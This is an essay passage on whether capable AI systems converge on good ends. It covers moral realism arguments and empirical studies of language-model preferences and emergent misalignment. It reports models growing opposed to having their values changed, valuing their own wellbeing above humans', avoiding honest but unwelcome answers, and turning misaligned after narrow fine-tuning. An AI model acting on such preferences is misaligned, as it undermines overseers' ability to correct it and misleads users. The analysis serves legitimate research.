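The intuition that we should protect our ends may depend partly on moral beliefs. A mother would refuse hypnosis that made her care about stamps instead of her daughter, but she might refuse because she thinks it would be wrong to neglect her daughter. The intuition is weaker without such a belief. A stamp collector might not mind waking up tomorrow as a keen coin collector. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author allows that a moral belief like the mother's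 could give an agent a reason not to change its goals, but adds that an argument for goal preservation in general can't assume moral realism.

The objection seems right about what rationality requires, but it is weaker against the prediction. A machine that ranks every action by how many paperclips it expects the action to produce will rank rewriting itself near the bottom, whether or not a machine that had already rewritten itself would be making a mistake. The prediction could still fail for an agent whose ends change without any such ranking, as the dancer's did.

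Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the prediction by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that instrumental rationality makes such an agent somewhat biased towards preserving its desires. But there are exceptions, even without threats or bargains. In an earlier draft, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the right button would make it want only to press the left one. Pressing the left button would serve its current goal, but would also make it want only to press the right one.

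Ends that change through reflection needn't improve. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that a new environment might prompt an AI to reflect on its values, which might then change. If people controlled it too coercively, it might have reasons not to endorse the goals they had given it. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, who appear on Blackman's podcast *Existentialist Risk*, argue that nobody can align a general intelligence with human values, because the abilities that make it general also leave it free to reject those values. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser could reject its goal, but a machine that started out kind could also reject kindness.

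### Entertaining a thought and accepting it

Häggström also answers the question about the Go-playing system's thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider whether a statement is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider any statement that people can, so the system could ask itself whether it is better to keep promises. But greater intelligence can make an agent less likely to accept a statement. For example, a very intelligent being can understand the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but will reject it because it is false.

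He thinks the system might reject "killing everyone has negative utility" for the same reason. To an agent that wants only to win at Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, its utility would be zero, so the statement would be false.

This doesn't follow, because the system could use our words as we do. A vegetarian waiter can truthfully tell a customer that the sirloin is better than the rump without wanting to eat either. Similarly, the system could learn what people mean when they call promise-keeping better than promise-breaking, and agree that it is better in that sense, without wanting to keep promises itself.

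Häggström has a stronger argument that allows for this. Suppose "negative utility" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the system's goal, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments, or a lower total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The system could then work out that killing everyone has negative utility. He imagines it replying that it cares about winning at Go, not about the Ten Commandments, and carrying on with its plan. So the system might be able to think all the thoughts in the right-hand column of the table, and might even accept them, without changing what it did.

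### The three conditions for moral convergence

The system's indifference to the Ten Commandments would be less plausible if they were objectively true. Häggström therefore asks what would have to hold for reflection to lead every sufficiently capable agent to moral ends. He takes three conditions from his earlier article, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019):

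1. There are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe.
2. Any sufficiently capable agent can learn them.
3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, the paperclip maximiser would give up its end, and his argument from goal integrity would mostly fail. He is sceptical but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Moral realists can make a good case for all three. It seems as certain as most things we know that agony is bad, whoever suffers it. We can't observe this badness, but we can't observe numbers either, and people have discovered a great deal about numbers by reasoning. *Against Coercion* says that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about values. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to be very good at mathematics, physics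 and psychology. It is conceivable that a mind could excel at all of these and still believe that the continents never move, but we wouldn't expect that of a powerful general reasoner, and realists can argue that we have no more reason to expect it to get ethics wrong.

On the third condition, realists can point out that reasoning has already changed what people pursue. Natural selection gave our ancestors drives that helped them leave descendants, yet some of those descendants use contraception, send money to distant strangers, and worry about the suffering of shrimp. Similarly, someone who didn't care about pain on Tuesdays would presumably start trying to avoid it once they saw that the day makes it no less bad. If reflection can change drives that are millions of years old, perhaps it could also change a drive to make paperclips.

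The philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, suggests on empirical grounds that the ability to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may develop together with the ability to respond to evidence. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers might be unable to remove the first ability without damaging the second. Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. Dung replies that an agent might recognise what is morally relevant without wanting to act on it.

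The comparison with mathematics is weakest where a wicked view is consistent. A mathematician who denies a theorem while accepting the axioms can find a contradiction if she reasons for long enough, but the madman who wants a nuclear war may never find one. If moral inquiry consists of making our beliefs fit together, it might only make his existing views more coherent. A realist has to say that reasoners can also recognise some moral truths directly, and show that any capable reasoner could do so.

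Müller and Cannon suggest that one could defend the orthogonality thesis by denying the first condition and holding that no goal is better than another. But then, they say, people who warn of existential risk could mean only that extinction is bad in their own ethics, and could not discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed. Häggström, who doubts moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. A moral realist can still accept the orthogonality thesis by denying one of the other two conditions, since convergence fails if any of the three is false.

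### Whether moral knowledge moves an agent

Kant and Hume disagree most directly about the third condition. According to Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?*, Kantians think that new knowledge should change what we want and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge, while Humeans deny this. Müller and Cannon likewise say that for Kant, greater rationality or intelligence brings better moral insight and better motivation.

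Kant thought that people regularly rank the moral incentive below self-love. So he supports the claim that moral knowledge moves a rational agent to some degree, but not the claim that it moves the agent enough to override self-love.

Hume argued in the *Treatise* that because moral judgements move people, and reason alone moves nobody, moral judgements can't be conclusions of reason. This makes it hard to satisfy both the second and the third condition. If an agent could learn moral truths by reasoning alone, Hume would say that knowing them need not move it. If moral judgement does move whoever makes it, then on his view it depends on sentiment, which a machine may lack. The realist needs moral knowledge that an agent can acquire by reasoning and that also moves it, which Kant thought existed and Hume thought impossible.

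Human history doesn't settle whether a general intelligence would revise its final ends. People who use contraception may simply want sex and free time more than they want children. People who send money abroad may have learned facts that appealed to a sympathy they already had. A Kantian would say that reasoning gave these people new ends, while a Humean would say that it showed them new ways to serve old ones.

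Häggström's third condition requires far more than moral internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes as linking sincere moral judgement to at least a minimal motivation. A machine might feel a faint reluctance to harm people but want paperclips much more, like Bostrom's agents with overriding desires. Dung also explains that many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

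Dung thinks that even the strongest form of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, people who can explain perfectly well what morality requires but feel no inclination to do it, as a professor of ethics might. Strong internalists accept that such people exist but deny that they sincerely judge that they ought to act morally. On this view, the professor must be using "ought" without fully meaning it, or must lack the moral concept. Strong internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and we can't use it to predict what will happen to a machine as it learns more. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement.

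A realist could reply that the machine would then be missing a truth, and that a superintelligence should miss very few. But the realist needs a reason to think that any sufficiently intelligent agent could reach the missing judgement. If the professor lacks it because she doesn't care about other people, more intelligence might give her better arguments and leave her just as indifferent. It is less obvious that capability is enough for knowing a moral truth if knowing it also requires being motivated by it.

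Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. So at most 41% favoured both, and the share may be much lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Someone who accepts both could still deny that moral judgements motivate strongly enough to meet Häggström's third condition.

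### Several stable sets of ends

Following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, Häggström describes an agent's changing ends as a path through the space of all possible ends, and asks where such paths could stop. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path could stop almost anywhere. If the three conditions hold, every path leads to the single point that objective morality prescribes. There might also be a moderate number of stopping points, or none, in which case an agent would keep changing its ends forever.

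A Norwegian who cares most about Norwegians and a Dane who cares most about Danes might both read widely and think carefully about whom to favour. Each could correct many mistakes without coming to prefer the other's country. Someone who cares about everyone equally might tell them that nationality is as arbitrary as the day of the week. They could answer that favouring compatriots is no more arbitrary than caring most about one's own children. All three might end up with consistent views that further reflection wouldn't change.

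If machines revise their final ends until they settle on stable ones, their designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, because many ends would not last. The designers' choices would still matter, since the ends a machine starts with would determine which stable ends it reaches. Häggström says the main task would be to find out which stable ends are good and to give a machine starting ends that lead to them.

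Even if morality is objective, agents that revise their final ends could settle on different ones. Häggström notes that objective morality might leave some choices open, and agents could break those ties differently.

### Objective morality might not favour humans

Even if every capable agent converged on the moral truth, people might not survive. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a world in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are not that arrangement, so it would convert us too.

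Müller and Cannon think some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it and note that it might not involve harming anyone. They add that it would be odd to keep calling such an outcome a risk. Dung similarly says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. But a person can believe an outcome would be best and still be sorry about it, and many people would want to know in advance if they were building a machine that might conclude that human extinction would be best.

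If hedonistic utilitarianism is instead true but doesn't automatically motivate machines, we would have to decide whether to build machines that serve the universe as a whole or machines that serve us. Häggström quotes Bostrom's proposed compromise, in which machines convert almost everything they can reach, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium (matter arranged to produce pleasure), but the Milky Way is kept for humans and other animals.

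Objective values might also have nothing to do with pleasure. A piece published by Oxford University Press suggests that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a cosmic purpose, or a God to whom human beings are irrelevant, and abandon their old ends for it. It argues that this is a special danger for anyone trying to build a reliably friendly machine. Such a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and feel pain, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kant was right, its values would then converge with those of other rational agents. A simpler machine that was merely efficient might never think about the cosmic purpose. The argument assumes that a machine can't reliably help people without understanding them from the inside, which is doubtful because a vet can be very good at helping snakes without knowing what it is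 like to be one.

These possibilities affect how much comfort we should take from the three conditions. Häggström argues that because we don't know whether they hold, we should give them a probability strictly between zero and one, which lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. Let *q* be the probability that all three hold, *r* the probability of a catastrophe if they don't, and *s* the probability if they do. The total risk is

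$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = (1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

With *q* at 0.4, *r* at 0.2 and *s* at zero, the risk falls from 0.2 to 0.12. Häggström doesn't give figures for *q*, *r* or *s*, but he puts the overall existential risk from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%. He assumes that *s* is smaller than *r* when he says that the conditions lower the risk. If morality required hedonium, *s* would be close to one.

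## What trained AI systems show about capability and ends

Philosophers have mostly argued about hypothetical agents, such as paperclip maximisers, but researchers can now examine many capable trained AI systems. A comparison with surgeons shows what this evidence can settle. One brilliant surgeon who steals from her patients is enough to show that surgical skill doesn't guarantee honesty. To find out whether skilled surgeons tend to be more honest than clumsy ones, we would have to study many of both. If the skilled ones were more honest, we would still have to ask whether skill had made them so or whether hospitals had checked surgeons' references before promoting them.

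One highly capable AI system with bad ends would refute the view that capability guarantees good ends. It wouldn't establish Bostrom's claim that almost any end could go with that level of capability. A capable system with good ends wouldn't refute his claim either, because the claim allows for such systems. Whether capability and good ends tend to go together in the systems people actually train is a separate, statistical question.

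To use either kind of evidence, we have to know a system's ends. A chess program's designers can point to the code that defines a win, but large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, contain no such code. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pre-training, and then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. Researchers have to infer any ends from the models' answers and actions.

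### Whether abler models are more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They put each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model preferred each outcome. They then looked for a utility function that would fit these choices. In their version, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability that the model chooses outcome A over outcome B is

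$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. The better these predictions match a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences, like those of the shopper with her three apples, became rarer, and the largest models had them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time.

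Most of these choices were hypothetical, so they had no consequences for the models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions of the kind people post on Quora, picked one and answered it. The more capable models again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles.

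Some of this trend may have little to do with values. Several models tended to pick an option because of its position, either first or second. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter shuffles the order, each choice is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible patterns among three options are circular, so a quarter of the model's triples will be circular. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a measure based only on ranks was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, with workplace tasks, the remaining correlation was only −0.25 and could easily have been due to chance.

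Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because preferences that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for measuring how reliably a model chooses. But a weak model that keeps picking the first option provides little evidence about whether capable models have better organised ends, because it may have no ends to organise.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices shows that a model has coherent values. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. For example, if a model prefers a new village library to a new bus shelter, it should also prefer a better-stocked library to the same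 bus shelter. A model passed this comparison only if it never chose the library less often as the library improved. The table gives the share of comparisons that three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
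| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one in both conditions, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge from underlying capability. They acknowledge that their test is strict, because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. The test also relies on a judgement about which differences make an outcome better, much as Broome said tests of consistency must. They used another language model to check that judgement and kept only the 100 sets of statements that passed.

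These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues compared models from ten developers, some far more capable than others, while the table compares three models from one family. Reasoning also generally makes a model more capable, so the second column is some evidence that capability and consistency are linked. But such a link doesn't explain why Mini did better than its larger counterpart.

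A model could also have orderly preferences and still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study this by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a parcel takes 10 days to arrive. One model always predicts 13 days, and another predicts 7 days half the time and 13 days the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias because it always makes the same error, while the second's is all variance because its predictions scatter around the right answer. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

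Hägele and colleagues gave several models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 responses to each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance, meaning inconsistency between its responses. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. They infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

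Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes steadier. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, for example, variance's share rises from 50% to 75%. The tasks also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think training had aimed the models at anything else. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model on a badly specified objective, which is the case that people who fear paperclip maximisers have in mind. A consistent error also needn't reveal an end, since a model that gets the same chemistry question wrong every time may just have learned a false fact.

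### Whether stated preferences are ends

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models first ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Their rankings were coherent, and utilities fitted to them correctly predicted 94% of further choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the instructions, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

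A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor would fund. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models were not already doing their best, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for excellent work. What the sponsor funded could also affect the work. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. But the models' own rankings made no detectable difference to the quality of their work.

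We said at the start that an agent has an end only if the end steers what it does. By that standard, these rankings look more like opinions than ends. However, an auditor might care much more about hospices than about opera houses and still audit both with equal care. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, preferences did affect which tasks the models took on. A language model's preferences seem to steer some of its behaviour, but none of these experiments seems to have found a final end that governs a model's conduct as making paperclips governs the imaginary maximiser's. The experiments therefore can't provide a clear example of a very capable agent devoted to an end, whether terrible or good.

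### Why capable models have similar preferences

Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of more capable models were more alike than those of weaker models, even across models from different developers. We wouldn't expect this if the ends of trained systems had no statistical connection with capability.

Only some of the shared tendencies sound reassuring. More capable models were generally more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which resembles goal integrity, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that they didn't find models resisting such changes. One capable model, GPT-4o, implicitly valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

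Wang and colleagues found a link between capability and a morally neutral preference. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models tended to choose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures to Celsius, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability. Developers have little reason to want it, since many customers would like to hand over tedious work. All 20 models, including the most capable, also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, such as, presumably, whether a forty-year-old beginner could still become a professional footballer.

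Capability seems to correlate with certain preferences, but this doesn't show that it produces them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences converge because developers pre-train the models on largely the same text. If they are right, the convergence doesn't show that any sufficiently capable system would have the same preferences.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together from human text. A language model answers by continuing a text plausibly, and the people who wrote its training texts mostly had ordinary moral views. Asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will probably add something like "morally wrong". Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it wouldn't suggest using people as raw material, because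 nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

Heylighen also thinks that any intelligence needs many values to work at all. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to examine $30^{60}$ sequences, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, to consider them all. The world outside chess offers far more possibilities. Animals can manage these because evolution gave them values that direct their attention to what matters, such as a dislike of bitter berries. Language models rely on the sense of what is relevant that they have absorbed from people. An agent that judged everything by the number of paperclips would, according to Heylighen, be unable to narrow down the possibilities.

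Heylighen's chess example counts against his argument. Chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves, yet they beat the best human players by estimating which positions are promising, with winning as their only goal. Heylighen could reply that such shortcuts don't carry over to an open world, where a machine would need much broader experience to recognise what is relevant. That may be true, but the machine could do that without having a sense of right and wrong, just as a burglar notices much the same things about a door as a locksmith does.

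A model that predicts human writing well must be able to continue a thriller in which the villain has a clever plan. Heylighen himself says that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions and blackmail notes. He also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for incriminating material on the user's boss. If models could acquire knowledge only along with good values, developers wouldn't need to guard against such behavior.

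Heylighen's argument therefore gives some reason to expect models trained on human text to start out with roughly human values, but it doesn't show that a capable agent couldn't have others. He also denies that language models have goals of their own, because they don't have to keep themselves alive as organisms do. He thinks they only apply learned values to goals their users give them, so his argument isn't evidence that capability leads to good final ends either.

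Developers later train models for good conduct, which makes the statistics even harder to interpret. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) point to growing evidence that more capable current models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety work, and say that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation comes largely from developers' choices rather than from capability itself.

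Capability might still affect a model's ends indirectly. A more capable model may be better at learning what its trainers reward, so the same safety training could work better on it. But if its trainers rewarded cruelty, it would presumably learn that faster too.

Researchers could separate these influences by testing models of different sizes before and after their training for good conduct. Wang and colleagues had no access to models that had only been pre-trained, so they couldn't tell which stage had produced the preferences they found. The aversion to tedium suggests that developers' intentions don't explain all of these preferences, although training can have effects nobody intended.

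### Changing a model's conduct by further training

Researchers can test the connection between skill and conduct more directly by retraining a model that already has the skills. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on examples of code with security holes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how the models could then give disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, although the training concerned only programming. Researchers call this result emergent misalignment. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not simply switched off their safeguards.

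Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. In some cases, they altered the network only by adding a tiny component called a rank-1 adapter and left the original weights unchanged.

The effect varies a good deal from one question to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the damage depends on what the model was like beforehand as well as on the new examples.

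These experiments make it hard to believe that a model's good conduct is inseparable from its intelligence, since a little training on bad code can undermine that conduct. They don't by themselves establish that a model can acquire bad ends and stay as capable as before. The training might also have damaged its skills, and only testing them before and after could rule that out. The add-on is small, so most skills plausibly survive, but a small change to a network can sometimes do a lot of harm. And a model that praises tyranny in conversation doesn't necessarily have tyranny as an end, just as a model's stated preference for saving lives may not make it work harder.

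Emergent misalignment also suggests that a language model's skills and ends are not separate components. Armstrong imagined engineers swapping one utility function for another and leaving the rest of the machine alone. If language models worked like that, training them to write bad code should have affected only their programming. Instead, it also changed their answers about politics and violence, as if the models had learned what sort of character writes such code. Engineers may therefore find it difficult to change one of a model's ends without disturbing others, or to teach it a skill without affecting its ends. This counts against the view that developers could easily give a language model any end they chose, but not against Bostrom's claim about what is possible.

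Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, the rate at which it chose the outcome it ranked highest fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. This modestly supports the idea that training can change what a system prefers without much reducing its tendency to act on its preferences. But the model was far from superintelligent, and ordinary citizens' preferences are much less peculiar than a paperclip maximiser's.

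### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Many people find it hard to believe that a highly intelligent machine could have foolish or wicked ends. Myers and Everett investigated this intuition in nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In two of the preliminary studies, participants read either optimistic or pessimistic expert accounts of how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic accounts expected future AI to be more moral, more trustworthy and more dangerous than those who read the pessimistic accounts did.

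This might only show that people associate one good quality with another. To address this possibility, participants in two further studies rated an AI much like current ones, read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality, and then rated it again. When the breakthrough increased its intelligence, they rated it as more moral, although they had read nothing about its morals improving. They also rated it as more dangerous.

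Across the studies, people inferred that a more intelligent AI would be better at moral thinking and more motivated to act morally. The first inference is fairly reasonable, since a machine that understands more of the world should usually understand more about what people consider right. The second requires a further premise about how moral understanding motivates an agent, a question on which Kant and Hume disagreed.

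These studies concern people's intuitions, so they provide no evidence about what AI systems are like. The intuition might be roughly accurate for today's models if developers take more care over the conduct of the most capable ones. But Myers and Everett point out that people who trust a machine because it is intelligent could be badly mistaken if a developer cut back on safety training. The machine would seem just as intelligent, so they would see no reason to trust it less.
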